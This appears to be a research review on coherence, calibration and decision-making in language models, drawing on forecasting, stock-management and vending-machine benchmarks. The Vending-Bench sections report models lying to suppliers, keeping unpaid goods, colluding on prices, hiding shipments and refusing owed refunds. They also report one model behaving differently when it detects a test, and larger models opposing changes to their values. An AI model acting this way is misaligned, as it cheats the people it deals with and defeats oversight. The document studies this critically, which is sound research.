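*Measuring Coherence in Predictive Models* (Reason, Shirvaikar and colleagues, 2026) studied a related property in other kinds of statistical model. Coherence here requires a model's current prediction to equal the average, under its own probabilities, of the predictions it would make after seeing new data. A weather model is incoherent if it gives a 30% chance of rain now but its own probabilities imply an average forecast of 40% after tonight's readings. TabPFN, a model for predicting from tables of data, had the lowest prediction error on seven of eight datasets, but on all five classification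 datasets it was at least ten times as incoherent as a method that was usually less accurate.

Incoherence can still lead to bad decisions. In one experiment, an incoherent model chose which data to collect next, using either of two formulas that give the same ranking for any coherent model. With one formula, it chose worse data than random selection. With the other, it did almost as well as an exact method. Across eight approximate models, the more incoherent a model was, the more distorted its ranking of options. But how much a changed choice harmed the decision depended on the model's accuracy and did not correlate with the amount of incoherence. Reason and colleagues therefore treat incoherence as a warning that a model's decisions may be bad, not as proof that they are.

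### Training for one and measuring the other

Comparisons between models cannot show whether accuracy makes models more coherent or coherence makes them more accurate. Training experiments are better evidence because they change one of these properties and then measure the other.

In *Scaling Open-Ended Reasoning To Predict the Future*, Chandak, Goel and colleagues (2025) trained Qwen3-8B, a small reasoning model, to forecast. They used about 50,000 questions written by other models from news articles, such as who would become Ukraine's prime minister by a certain date. The model named one answer and gave the probability q that it was right. A right answer received one point plus a confidence-based score of 1 − (1 − q)², while a wrong answer received only a confidence-based score of −q². An answer given with 70% confidence therefore received 1.91 if right and −0.49 if wrong.

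Although the training did not reward consistency, the model became more consistent on Paleka and colleagues' checks for events up to 2028, improving by 44% on their measure based on betting profits and by 19% on the one based on statistical noise. The model kept the same size and design, so differences between model families cannot explain the change. On new questions, its probabilities were also better overall than those of GPT-OSS-120B, a much larger model.

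When Chandak and colleagues rewarded the model only for right answers, its probabilities ended up scoring worse than if it had put zero confidence in every answer. Rewarding only the probability score led the model to answer "Unknown" with almost no confidence about 40% of the time.

Dragonevskiy trained Qwen2.5-1.5B, a small model even by the standards of open models, for coherence. All the training versions taught it facts. One also penalised it for the profit an opponent could make by betting on its answers, either on a statement and its negation or on the same statement in Russian and English. Another used a weaker form of this penalty and added a calibration term, which penalised probabilities far from the truth on statements with known answers.

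| | Before training | Facts only | Facts and coherence | Facts, coherence and calibration |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Incoherence between a statement and its negation | 0.237 | 0.282 | 0.003 | 0.0015 |
| Accuracy on new facts | 55.3% | 83.2% | 78.9% | 84.8% |
| Accuracy on chains of comparisons | 73.0% | 94.0% | 70.4% | 91.4% |

Without the calibration term, coherence improved greatly, but two of the four runs ended up performing no better than chance on the chains of comparisons. In some of the failed answers, every probability was 50%. In others, the probabilities were extreme and agreed with one another but not with the facts. The models had satisfied the penalty in ways that a consistency test cannot detect, which is a reason for caution about Andrews's proposal to train models on such tests.

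The calibration term mostly prevented these failures, but accuracy on facts was only 1.6 percentage points higher than with training on facts alone, well within the variation between runs, and accuracy on the chains was slightly lower. With a 7-billion-parameter model, one of four runs still fell to about 51% accuracy on facts, although later trials with other settings avoided this. Training for coherence can leave accuracy intact, but these experiments do not show that it improves accuracy.

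Training on facts alone raised accuracy by 28 points without making the model more coherent. Adding only the calibration term cut the incoherence between statements and their negations to 0.118, but it did not reduce the contradictions between Russian and English. Together with the results of Chandak and colleagues, this suggests that rewarding accurate probabilities, not just right answers, improves coherence. Even with that reward, a model may give different probabilities when the format of the question changes.

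### Sensible choices from bad estimates

A forecast affects a client only through the decision based on it. In *Do Large Language Models Know What They Are Capable Of?* (2025), Barkan, Black and Sourbut offered models a series of nine contracts to write computer programs. A model earned $1 for a working program and lost $1 for a faulty one. Before each contract, it estimated its chance of success and decided whether to accept. The researchers chose the tasks so that each model could solve half of them on average. Accepting every contract would earn nothing on average, while a model that knew exactly which tasks it could solve would earn about $4.50.

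The models' choices were roughly rational given their own estimates. Nearly all their decisions fitted a rule of accepting a contract when their estimated chance of success was above a cutoff and declining it otherwise. The researchers let this cutoff depend on how much the model had earned so far.

Barkan and colleagues also calculated the utility functions implied by these cutoffs and found that each model preferred more money to less. The method of calculation almost guaranteed this result. If p is the cutoff, a model is indifferent when p × (the value of gaining $1) equals (1 − p) × (the value lost by losing $1). If one of those values is positive, the other must be too, for any cutoff between 0 and 1. The evidence for rationality is therefore only that the models kept to their cutoffs.

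The models' weak point was estimating their chances of success, which every model overestimated, even after repeated failures. Suppose a model earns $1 for completing a task and loses $1 for failing, and it estimates an 80% chance of success when the real chance is 40%. It expects to earn 0.8 − 0.2 = $0.60, so accepting the task is rational given that estimate, but it will lose 0.6 − 0.4 = $0.20 on average. The same kind of error costs more when failure is expensive. If a faulty program cost $9, a model that estimated 95% when its real chance was 80% would expect to earn $0.50 but would lose $1 on average.

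In the experiment, GPT-4.1 kept accepting nearly every contract and earned almost nothing, so overconfidence cost it almost the whole $4.50. Claude 3.5 Sonnet became more selective in response to its failures, and by the fifth contract it was accepting about half. Its profits rose although it got no better at telling easy tasks from hard ones. Its estimates were too high but already ranked the tasks partly correctly, so a stricter cutoff removed more bad contracts than good ones.

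Both models would score about the same on a consistency test, because both applied their estimates in an orderly way. They differed in how they responded to evidence that the estimates were wrong. The researchers switched off hidden reasoning for this experiment, since a model could otherwise have solved the task before estimating its chances. The newest models they tested were GPT-5.1 and Claude Sonnet 4.5. Current models may estimate their own abilities better, but a test that looked only at their choices would not show whether they do.

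### Questionnaires and behaviour

In the contract experiment, a model's estimate of its chances predicted its next action well. Broader self-descriptions, such as answers to the questionnaires in Zhou and colleagues' benchmark, predict much less.

Kocielnik, Han and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking Psychometric Evaluation of LLMs*, gave 11 models questionnaires and then measured their behaviour on four tasks. One questionnaire covered the Big Five, a standard set of broad personality traits such as conscientiousness. The other asked about the task itself, for example whether the model intended to turn over cards carefully in a card game about risk. They ran each model about 54 times on each task, varying the settings and prompts, and checked whether runs with higher questionnaire scores also showed more of the matching behaviour.

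| Task | Correlation with task-specific answers, same conversation | Correlation with task-specific answers, separate conversations |
|---|---|---|
| Risk-taking | 0.22 | 0.12 |
| Giving in to social pressure | 0.47 | −0.07 |
| Matching confidence to knowledge | 0.67 | 0.53 |

On the fourth task, which measured implicit bias, the relationship was reversed, and models that reported a stronger intention to avoid stereotypes produced more of them. Big Five scores predicted essentially nothing on any task.

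For risk-taking, the result that matters most for economic decisions, the correlation was 0.12, so the questionnaire accounted for about 1.4% of the variation in behaviour. For social pressure, the model's answers were linked to its behaviour only while those answers were still in its context, so the questionnaire seems to have influenced the behaviour it was supposed to predict. Telling models to play particular characters made their questionnaire answers steadier across conversations but did not make their behaviour match those answers.

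A model can answer questionnaires consistently even when its answers are a poor guide to how it responds to everyday requests. Song, Choi and colleagues (2025), in *Human Psychometric Questionnaires Mischaracterize LLM Behavior*, compared eight open models' questionnaire answers with the probabilities the models gave to various replies to such requests, which people had linked to particular values and traits. Long and short questionnaires on the same subject ranked a model's values or traits in similar orders, with average correlations of 0.74 and 0.77. The average correlations between the questionnaires and the replies were only 0.11 to 0.31.

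The replies had some relation to what the questionnaires measure, because people's questionnaire answers predicted which replies they identified with. Song and colleagues found that it is often obvious which trait a question is about, so a model can recognise the trait and answer every question about it in the same agreeable way. When they rewrote the questions to hide the trait, the models' answers became less consistent. If a model describes itself as a careful investor throughout a long questionnaire, that may show only that it recognised the subject. To find out how it invests, a tester has to give it investment decisions, preferably in a new conversation without its earlier answers.

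## Whether systems act on what they know over many steps

Someone who runs a shop or a fund makes hundreds of connected decisions. They have to notice when conditions change, respond in time and deal with the results of their own earlier choices. A test question that contains all the relevant facts covers little of this, so researchers have also built tests that simulate weeks or months of work.

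### What a single question leaves out

Suppose a shop needs 20 more units of stock. A cheaper supplier would save it $50, but there is a 10% chance that this supplier is in trouble and will deliver nothing, which would cost the shop $400 in lost sales. The shop can pay $25 to find out whether the supplier is in trouble before ordering.

| Plan | Expected cost, compared with a successful cheap delivery |
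|---|---|
| Use a reliable supplier | $50 |
| Use the cheap supplier without checking | 0.1 × $400 = $40 |
| Pay to check, and use the reliable supplier only if necessary | $25 + (0.1 × $50) = $30 |

Checking is the best plan here. But if the chance of trouble were 5%, checking would cost $27.50 and using the cheap supplier without checking would cost $20, so the information would not be worth buying.

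An exam question would state the 10%, but a real manager has to estimate it from late deliveries and half-filled orders. The supplier's condition is a hidden state, which means it affects the outcome but the manager cannot observe it directly. Costs can also appear long after the decision that caused them. If goods take three weeks to arrive, a manager who orders too little will place at least two more orders before discovering the mistake.

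Mistakes also change the decisions that follow. A shop that buys too much stock one week starts the next with less cash and less space, whereas a wrong answer to one exam question doesn't change the next question.

### The knowing-doing gap

A system can do badly at a task with many steps because it misreads the situation, or because it makes the wrong choice despite reading the situation correctly. The knowing-doing gap is the difference between what a system correctly states about a decision and what it then does.

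Schmied, Bornschein and colleagues (*LLMs are Greedy Agents*, 2025) measured the gap between what models know and what they do using a multi-armed bandit, a standard problem named after slot machines. The player has 50 presses to earn as much as possible from several buttons with different average rewards. The best button so far is a safe choice, but an untried one might be better.

A well-known rule called UCB, for "upper confidence bound", gives each button a score and presses the one with the highest. In a common version, the score is

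average reward so far + √(2 ln t ÷ n)

where t is the total number of presses and n is the number of times the player has pressed that button. After 20 presses, a button that has averaged 0.5 over ten presses scores about 1.27, while one that has averaged 0.3 over two presses scores about 2.03. The rule picks the second button because the player knows so little about it. It tries every button at least once, since n = 0 makes the score infinite.

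The researchers told Gemma 2 27B, a mid-sized open model that Google released in 2024, to write out the UCB rule, calculate the scores and act on them. They counted its reasoning as correct if it identified the button with the highest score, which it did 87% of the time. But it pressed that button only 21% of the time, and in 58% of cases it pressed the best of the buttons it had already tried.

Schmied and colleagues describe these two figures as shares of the presses with correct reasoning, but their breakdown suggests they are shares of all presses. If so, the model acted on its own correct calculation about 24% of the time (21 ÷ 87). Under either interpretation, it usually did not act on a calculation it had just completed.

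This gap is specifically a failure to explore, because the best button overall can differ from the best one tried so far only while some buttons remain untried. In a related test with ten buttons, the same model left three or four of them untried on average. When the researchers had it try every button at the start, it did almost as well as UCB. Training a smaller Gemma model with a bonus for each new button also raised the share of buttons it tried from about 50% to 70%.

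### Twenty-six weeks of stock orders

In *STOCKTAKE*, Deb and Krishnan (2026) looked for the gap in a longer task with newer models. The model manages an electronics importer's stock for 26 weeks and tries to minimise total cost. Customers want about 20 units a week.

- Sea freight costs about $4 a unit and usually takes three weeks.
- Air freight costs $15 a unit and arrives the next week, with a limit of 20 units a week.
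- Each unit in stock or in transit costs $1 a week.
- Each missed sale costs $20.

Six hidden processes affect these costs: demand, the cheapest supplier's reliability, freight prices, port congestion, product quality and disruption at the Suez Canal. The model sees only signs of them, such as recent sales and waiting times at the port. Some signs are misleading. The supplier's scorecard always shows a grade one step better than the true one, and a false alarm at the canal looks exactly like the first week of a real closure. The model can buy a report on the canal for $30 or on the supplier for $25. It must also explain each week's order in writing, which gives the researchers a record of what it believed.

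Because the model's actions don't affect the hidden processes, Deb and Krishnan could fix each 26-week history in advance and give every model the same 50 histories. They compared each model's costs with those of two automatic policies.

The simple rule uses none of the signs and orders enough to bring stock, including goods in transit, up to a fixed level. That level is four weeks of expected demand (80 units) plus a safety margin of 1.67 × 4 × √4 (about 13 units).

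The Bayesian policy receives the same weekly information as the model. It uses Bayes' rule to calculate the probability of each hidden state, simulates about 200 possible futures and picks the cheapest action from a short list. Reference policies in some earlier benchmarks had access to hidden facts, so a model might fall short of them just because it had less information. The Bayesian policy's only such advantage is that it is given the exact probabilities with which each process changes, while the model gets a description in words.

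A model's skill score is

(cost of simple rule − model's cost) ÷ (cost of simple rule − cost of Bayesian policy)

In one history, the simple rule cost $9,101, the Bayesian policy averaged $6,932 and Claude Sonnet 5 spent $8,539. Its skill was (9,101 − 8,539) ÷ (9,101 − 6,932) = 562 ÷ 2,169, or 0.26, so it saved about a quarter as much as the Bayesian policy did. A model with negative skill would have done better to ignore the signs. A model can score above 1 because the Bayesian policy does not make the best choice in every history.

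| | Disruptions named | Average delay in naming them | Average skill | Histories in which it beat the simple rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 88% | 0.40 weeks | 0.62 | 42 of 50 |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 88% | 0.42 weeks | 0.49 | 40 of 50 |
| Grok 4.5 | 87% | 0.32 weeks | −0.13 | 21 of 50 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 84% | 0.32 weeks | −0.23 | 28 of 50 |

The models were about equally good at naming disruptions, but their costs differed greatly. DeepSeek beat the simple rule more often than not, with a median skill of 0.15, but still had the lowest average because its bad results were so expensive. Claude did best when a long spell of port congestion overlapped with rising demand (0.70), while GPT-5.4 did best when three or more problems overlapped (0.86) and worst with brief, separate ones (0.21).

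### Too little and too much

The worked example shows one way a system can fail to act on what it knows. The port was congested from week 17 to week 24, and demand rose from week 20. Claude noticed the trouble in week 16 and skipped its sea order, hoping that conditions would ease. By week 22 it had been out of stock for two weeks, yet it ordered nothing because it had 104 units in transit. Those units were stuck in the congestion it had reported. An order placed that week would have taken about three weeks and arrived as the port cleared. Each of Claude's four weeks without stock cost between $660 and $823.

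DeepSeek made the opposite mistake in a history with a two-week canal closure. It correctly identified the closure, then fixed its freight rate for four weeks, flew in extra units and ordered 80 more by sea when it already had 117 in transit. That was nearly ten weeks of normal demand. The closure soon ended, but DeepSeek still had to pay for the goods, and its skill was −1.45.

GPT-5.4 tended to do too little. In 63% of the histories with serious quality problems, it never paid $40 to inspect a delivery, although it mentioned the problems in its explanations.

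Deb and Krishnan also counted how often the model ran short of stock in weeks with a disruption. This count does not capture overreaction, because a model that overpays for extra stock rarely runs short.

| Disrupted weeks that ended in a shortage | Model named the problem | Model did not name it |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 34% | 19% |
| GPT-5.4 | 26% | 14% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 26% | 11% |
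| Grok 4.5 | 24% | 12% |

Severe disruptions are easier to notice and more likely to empty the shelves, so shortages can be more common when a model names a problem, even though naming it did not cause them. A shortage may also result from an order placed weeks earlier, when nothing was wrong. Comparing the models' shortage rates with the Bayesian policy's in the same weeks would show how many shortages the models could have avoided.

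Deb and Krishnan conclude that the models fail mostly at acting rather than at reading the situation. The evidence is weaker than the detection rates suggest, because those rates do not penalise false alarms. A model that reported all six problems every week would name every disruption with no delay. DeepSeek and Grok may have named real problems quickly because they also reported many that did not exist, and responding to those costs money. Deb and Krishnan partly rule this out for Claude. In the nine histories where it did worse than the simple rule, about nine in ten of its air orders coincided with a real disruption. They give no similar figure for DeepSeek or Grok.

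A system can also identify a problem but misjudge how long it will last. A manager who knows that the port is congested but expects the congestion to clear next week will order too little because of a bad forecast. Claude's decision to wait for conditions to ease may have been this kind of mistake. The Bayesian policy is much less likely to make it because it accounts for how long congestion tends to last.

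The study covers only one product and one prompt, and it tested each model once in each history. GPT-5 mini judged which problems each explanation named, and a second model agreed with it on 89% of the labels that mattered. Still, the difference of 0.85 between the highest and lowest average skill is too large to attribute to chance in single runs.

### Near-optimal play in the laboratory

Li, Zhang and colleagues (2025) reached a much more favourable conclusion in *Large Language Models are Near-Optimal Decision-Makers with a Non-Human Learning Behavior*. They gave three standard psychology tasks to five models and 360 people, with 120 people per task.

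- Iowa Gambling Task: the player draws 80 cards from four decks. Two decks offer bigger rewards but lose out in the long run because of their penalties. All five models beat people.
- Cambridge Gambling Task: a coin is hidden in one of ten red or blue boxes, and the player bets part of their score on its colour. Claude 3.5 Sonnet, o4-mini and DeepSeek-R1 beat people, GPT-4o matched them and Gemini 1.5 Pro did worse.
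- Wisconsin Card Sorting Task: the player matches cards by a hidden rule that changes without warning. Every model beat people except DeepSeek-R1, which matched them.

This result seems to conflict with the one for Gemma, since the Iowa task is also a bandit problem, but the Iowa task has only four decks to explore and the models tested on it were more capable. All three tasks are also easier than managing stock, because the model saw the result of each choice at once and its prompt listed all its earlier choices and results. A player who draws from a bad deck can also switch on the next turn, while an importer who orders too much has to store and pay for the surplus.

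The meaning of "near-optimal" also depends on a convention in the Cambridge task. Li and colleagues define the best strategy as always betting the maximum, 95% of the current score, on the more common colour. With six red boxes and four blue ones, this strategy raises the score by 19% on average. But a player with 100 points who wins one bet and loses the next has fewer than 10 left. An agent that values every doubling of its score equally would bet 20% of its score at these odds and 80% when nine of the ten boxes are the same colour.

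People behaved more like this cautious agent. They bet about 25% when the odds were poor and more as the odds improved, although they sometimes made the mistake of choosing the less likely colour. o4-mini and DeepSeek-R1 had the highest scores and bet about 90% whatever the odds. Someone choosing a manager for their savings might reasonably prefer the human betting pattern.

### A year with a vending machine

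In *Vending-Bench*, Petersson (2025) tested whether models could run a simple business for a long time. The tasks were easy, such as ordering stock and setting prices, but every model had some runs that went badly wrong. Models forgot orders, misread delivery schedules or got stuck in long, irrelevant exchanges from which they rarely recovered. These failures did not cluster around the point when a model's context window (the text it can work with at one time) became full, so running out of memory does not seem to explain them.

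*Vending-Bench 2* is the current version of Vending-Bench, a benchmark from Andon Labs, which tests AI agents in simulated and real businesses. A model starts with $500 and has a simulated year to make as much money as it can from a vending machine. It finds suppliers online, negotiates by email, stocks the machine and pays a $2 daily fee. Suppliers may overcharge, switch the goods or go out of business, and customers may demand refunds. The score is the bank balance at the end of the year.

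Andon Labs' *Opus 5.5, GPT-6 Sol and Grok 4.7 on Vending-Bench* (2026) gives results from September 2026. The table also lists what the company reported about how each model behaved.

| | Average balance | Conduct |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | $15,515 | Never lied |
| GPT-6 Sol | $14,428 | Lied to suppliers and kept goods it had not paid for |
| Claude Opus 5 | $11,182 | Proposed or joined price-fixing in all six of its competitive games |
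| Grok 4.7 | $10,537 | Lied to suppliers and rivals, hid duplicate shipments and refused most refunds |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | $9,235 | Lied to suppliers and refused refunds, but rejected price-fixing |

Current models are clearly better at this than those of early 2025, but they still have much room to improve. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, cites an estimate by Andon Labs that a strong human strategy could make about $63,000. GPT-6 Astra made about a quarter of that. The $63,000 is an estimate of what a strategy could make, not the result of a person playing for a simulated year.

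The balance also leaves out what the model costs to run. A simulated year costs $810 in fees with GPT-6 Astra and $104 with GPT-6 Sol. If the simulated dollars were real, those fees would cut Astra's lead over Sol from $1,087 to $381.

In the competitive version, Vending-Bench Arena, several models run vending machines at the same location and can email one another. GPT-6 Sol averaged $10,530 over four games, compared with $8,094 for Opus 5.5 and $7,930 for Grok 4.7. All three made less than they did when running a machine alone.

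Vending Times' *AI models collude, break deals in simulated vending competition* (2026) describes an earlier game in which GPT-5.6 Sol suggested a minimum price to its rivals and soon sold below it. The article gives $11,182 as Opus 5's average in that contest, but Andon Labs' leaderboard lists the same figure for Opus 5 playing alone.

### Profit by deception

Andon Labs counts a false statement as a lie only if the model had the true figure available or its reasoning shows that it invented the number. In one run, Opus 5.5 was paying its supplier $1.35 for a soda but told another supplier that it was paying $1.00, a price it had asked for but not received. The second supplier matched the $1.00 price.

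Opus 5.5 knew what it was paying and acted effectively on its goal, so this was not a case of the knowing-doing gap. The goal came from the prompt, which tells the model to maximise its profits and that it will be judged "solely" on its bank balance, with no credit for honest dealing.

That instruction does not fully explain the behaviour, because GPT-6 Astra had the same goal, made the most money and never lied. A company that gives a human buyer a profit target would still expect the buyer not to invent quotes. The results show that a system can score highly while acting in ways that few owners would accept and that could expose them to lawsuits.

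Honesty may still reduce some models' earnings. Andon Labs' *Opus 4.8 on Vending-Bench* (2026) reports that Claude Opus 4.8 took part in less price-fixing than its recent predecessors, showed none of their deception and made less money. But it may have made less because suppliers cheated it. According to a post collected by Backlist, Anthropic's own documentation for Opus 4.8 lists weak resistance to hostile agents among the model's failings, and many suppliers in Vending-Bench 2 try to cheat. It is therefore unclear how much of the drop in earnings came from the model's honesty.

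Opus 4.8 may have behaved well because it expected someone to check; Andon Labs' *Learnings from testing Claude Opus 4.8* (2026) includes the phrase "Scared of getting caught". If so, it might behave worse in a business where nobody checks. Andon Labs' *Fable 5 on Vending-Bench* (2026) describes the next model tested, Claude Fable 5, as a step back towards the earlier misconduct, and says the model made excuses for it in its reasoning.

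### What the balance measures

Zhu and Chang, whose simulated hotel market gave very different results depending on the form of the offers, propose four checks for such simulations. Vending-Bench does well on the check that the compared systems work under the same rules, but the other three raise doubts about what its score means.

Telling a model to seek profit does not guarantee that it will do so effectively. When Zhu and Chang told a model acting as a seller to press harder for profit, its average profit fell from 57.5 to 33.8, although they tried this with only three buyers. A useful test for Vending-Bench would be to run the same model with the current prompt and with one that also requires honest dealing. The difference in balance would show how much of the score came from deception.

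Andon Labs averages five or six runs for each model, and the results vary widely. Opus 5 averaged a balance of $11,182 ± $2,094, and the older Opus 4.7 averaged $10,937 ± $1,181. The $245 gap is much smaller than either margin, so their order on the leaderboard could easily be due to chance. Chance is a much less likely explanation for the difference between GPT-6 Astra and Opus 4.7.

The remaining check is whether the accounts include everyone affected, because a model's bank balance doesn't separate income that benefits both sides from income gained at a customer's expense. When a model refuses a $3 refund that it owes, its balance is $3 higher and the customer is $3 poorer, so the model has created nothing. If it stocks a drink that people want on a hot day, both the model and its customers gain.

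Zhu and Chang show that one party's result can be misleading. They replaced the language-model sellers with two simple programs and measured the effect of the marketplace rules. Buyers gained 44.0 units with either program, but the total gain to buyers and sellers fell by 24.5 units with the program that maximised profit and rose by 18.7 with the one that forced unwanted extras on buyers.

Another problem is that a model may realise the business is not real. 新智元's *AI开售货机一年 Claude猜考场排第12* (2026), a Chinese news report, describes how Claude Fable 5.2 recognised Vending-Bench 2 and recalled details from the paper about it. It suspected that a supplier's bankruptcy was a trap and that complaints were test questions. It placed small orders that did not qualify for wholesale prices, bargained weakly and finished 12th. Some of its suspicions were correct, since the benchmark does include dishonest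 suppliers. But if a model behaves differently when it detects a test, its score does not show whether it would do better or worse in a real shop.

### A real shop

Anthropic's *Project Vend* (2025) describes a real shop that Anthropic and Andon Labs set up in Anthropic's San Francisco office for a version of Claude to run. In the first phase, Claude lost money, sold metal cubes at a loss and at one point claimed to be a human wearing a blue blazer.

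Newer models and better tools made the second phase more successful. The shop expanded to New York and London, and weeks with a loss became rare. One of the most useful changes was a procedure that required Claude to look up a product's cost and availability before quoting a price or delivery time. Claude could have found this information in the first phase, but it had often answered without looking. Such a procedure is a simple way to get a system to act on the information available to it more often.

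Adding an AI manager helped less. It cut discounts by about 80%, but tripled refunds and approved about eight requests for lenient treatment of customers for every one it refused. Anthropic points out that the manager ran on the same model as the shopkeeper, so it had many of the same weaknesses.

Staff kept finding new mistakes. The shopkeeper offered someone a security job at $10 an hour, well below California's minimum wage, and both AIs were ready to sign an onion contract that a 1958 law forbids. Neither mistake was an arithmetic error. For the onion contract, the AIs had researched prices and worked out who would pay whom, but had not checked whether the deal was legal.

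Claude models in the simulation refused refunds that customers were entitled to, while those running the real office shop gave away too much. Anthropic thinks the shop's models acted like a friend instead of a business because they were trained to be helpful. The comparison is loose because the shop used older models than the recent Vending-Bench runs, and its customers were colleagues who enjoyed testing its limits. Even so, the simulated results alone would have led an owner to prepare for the wrong problem.

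People also did a lot of the work, including delivering goods, stacking shelves and rescuing the AIs from awkward situations, and the shopkeeper could not buy anything without human approval. The profits therefore do not show what the shopkeeper would have earned on its own. Futurism describes an AI-run kiosk that started with $1,000 and went broke on purchases that included a PlayStation 5 and a live fish.

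Andon Labs has since begun *Make Me a Million-Bench*, in which AI systems think up their own real businesses and compete to make the most money. In early December 2026, eight of these businesses, including a funeral-programme printer and a translation service, had made 11 sales between them and lost a total of $1,142. New businesses often lose money at first, so it is too early to judge these eight, but because the customers are real, the results cannot come from simulated customers who are too easy to please.

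### Work for an employer

Most people who use AI at work want it to finish a piece of work, not run a business for them. *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) tested six models on tasks that Epoch AI's staff do themselves. None of the models met Epoch's standard for its employees on any task.

The two strongest systems, Claude Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra, are roughly level on Epoch's index of general benchmarks. On tasks from Epoch's own work, though, graders scored Fable 5.2 at about 82% of the employee standard on average and GPT-6.2 Astra at 65%. Fable 5.2 had come only 12th on the vending machine task, so doing well at one long task is not a reliable sign of doing well at another.

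The models' faults in research tasks resemble those in the simulations. They tended to settle for their first attempt, much as Gemma kept pressing a button it had already tried, and they struggled to pick out the most important findings. But the test covers one employer with high standards, and some results were better, with two Claude models analysing a data centre as well as a contractor would.

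The models also preferred their own output to better work by people. An employer who asks a model to check its own report may therefore learn little about whether the report is good enough, and will need a person or a separate test to judge it.

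## What a score says about goals and agency

Suppose a model that advises savers passes 100 separate consistency checks. It is tempting to conclude that the model wants something, and the reasoning usually goes like this:

1. The model's answers in the test satisfied the axioms.
2. Its answers to other questions would satisfy them too.
3. It therefore maximises some utility function.
4. It therefore has goals.
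5. It will pursue those goals in new situations.

The test observed only the first of these. Each of the other claims goes further and needs its own evidence.

### From test answers to a utility function

Statistics can support the second claim. A model that would fail 3% of a large pool of checks has only about a 5% chance of passing 100 drawn from it at random. A perfect score on those 100 therefore suggests a failure rate below 3%, but only for checks from that pool. GPT-3.5, for example, was almost perfectly consistent at first but became less consistent when Chen and colleagues quoted the prices the other way round.

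A representation theorem supports the third claim, but only in the sense that the model behaves as if it were maximising some utility function. The theorem does not establish how the model produced its choices. A program that always returns the larger of two numbers has complete and transitive preferences in this sense, but we would not conclude from this that it wants large numbers.

The theorem also doesn't establish whether the same function will fit future choices, or which function is the right one. If the savings model always recommends the fund with lower fees, it may be serving the client or repeating popular advice. Both explanations fit every answer until the model is asked about a case where the fund with lower fees is a bad choice.

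### Do capable agents become coherent?

Some theorists think capable agents will become coherent and acquire goals for the same reason. In *The Basic AI Drives* (2008), the computer scientist Steve Omohundro argued that an AI system able to modify itself would remove its own inconsistencies, because they waste resources it could use to pursue its goals. He also expected it to protect its utility function, because a version with different goals would do less to achieve its current ones.

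The AI researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky makes a similar case, using a hospital budget to show that inconsistency can do harm even when nobody is trying to exploit it. Suppose a hospital spends $1 million to save one patient but refuses to spend $100,000 each to save ten others. By moving the money, it could save nine more lives at the same cost. If no such improvement is possible, the hospital's decisions fit a single price per life, whether or not anyone has written that price down.

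The AI safety researcher Rohin Shah objects that an agent can be described as a maximiser too easily for the description to show that it has goals. *Comment on Coherence arguments do not imply goal directed behavior* sets out his argument as two premises: all behaviour maximises some utility function, and not all behaviour is goal-directed. AI Impacts' *What do coherence arguments imply about the behavior of advanced AI?* explains the first premise by pointing out that, whatever an agent has done, some utility function ranks that exact history above every other. A robot that only twitches is coherent if its utility is 1 for a lifetime of those twitches and 0 for anything else.

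Consistency tests can still rule out some behavior. In a GARP test, the tester defines the outcomes as quantities of goods, such as apples and pears, and many sets of purchases then fit no utility function. The twitching robot passes only because its outcomes are whole histories, described in unlimited detail.

Grace (2021), in *Coherence arguments imply a force for goal-directed behavior*, replies to Shah that coherence arguments still matter. An agent that keeps losing things it cares about through inconsistent choices has a reason to become more consistent, even if logic does not force it to. But this pressure acts only on an agent that already cares about outcomes and can notice and correct its losses. It therefore cannot show that a language model has goals, though it might explain how a system with vague goals could come to have sharper ones.

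The philosopher Elliott Thornley challenges another part of the argument, the claim that an agent with incomplete preferences must end up worse off. As in the choice between the army and the priesthood, such an agent can avoid the loss by remembering what it has turned down. Thornley also thinks incomplete preferences could be useful for AI safety, because an agent with no preference between being shut down early and being shut down late would not spend resources to influence which happens. If Thornley is right, a model could be very capable and still have gaps in its preferences that a forced-choice test would not reveal.

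### Utility Engineering

*Utility Engineering* (Mazeika, Yin and colleagues, 2025) presents the strongest experimental case for goals in language models. The researchers wrote 500 short descriptions of possible states of the world, from "You receive a pet parrot" to AIs gaining the right to own property. They showed 23 models pairs of these descriptions and asked which outcome the model would prefer, allowing only "A" or "B" as an answer. They presented each pair in both orders and combined the results into a probability of choosing one outcome over the other.

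They then fitted a utility to each outcome. Because answers vary, the fitted utility of an outcome x is a bell curve with mean μ(x) and variance σ²(x). The predicted chance that the model picks x over y is

Φ((μ(x) − μ(y)) ÷ √(σ²(x) + σ²(y)))

where Φ converts a distance on the standard bell curve into a probability. If the means differ by 1 and each variance is 0.5, the model should pick x about 84% of the time. The better these predictions match the model's actual choices, the more coherent its preferences are.

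The fit improved with model size. In the largest models, fewer than 1% of randomly chosen sets of three outcomes produced a cycle, compared with 25% for coin tosses. Larger models also came closer to valuing a lottery at the average utility of its prizes, even when they had to supply the probabilities themselves. For example, the utility of a Democrat winning the 2028 US presidential election roughly matched the average over the individual candidates.

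Some of the fitted values were disturbing. The researchers asked about various numbers of lives saved in different countries and fitted a curve of the form

U(N) = a ln N + b

to each country, where N is the number of lives. They then worked out how many lives in one country had the same utility as one life in another. By this measure, GPT-4o would trade about ten American lives for one Japanese life. It also valued its own wellbeing above that of a middle-class American. Larger models were more opposed to future changes in their values, as Omohundro had predicted for self-improving systems, although the researchers say this doesn't show that current models actively resist such changes. More reassuringly, larger models mostly disliked outcomes that would give an AI coercive power.

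The ten-to-one figure is calculated from the utility curves, and GPT-4o never made such a trade. If two countries' curves have the same slope, a ratio of ten means that the difference in utility between one Japanese life and one American life equals the difference between saving 1,000 people and saving 100 in the same country. Because utility rises with the logarithm of the number of lives, a moderate difference in utility corresponds to a large difference in lives. The bias may still be real, and Mazeika and colleagues note that the same model may deny it when asked directly.

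Three of their results go beyond "behaves as if":

- A simple formula could predict an outcome's fitted utility from the model's internal activity, and it did so more accurately in larger models. The information is therefore present inside the model. But a formula like this can also pick up information that plays no part in the model's choices. A stronger test would change that internal activity and see whether the choices changed too.
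- Larger models valued some situations according to where they were likely to lead. They ranked a situation with a 70% chance of a good ending above one with a 20% chance, as a planner would. The pattern disappeared when the researchers substituted unrealistic probabilities.
- When models answered open questions, such as which painting to save from a museum fire, the largest ones named their highest-utility option more than 60% of the time.

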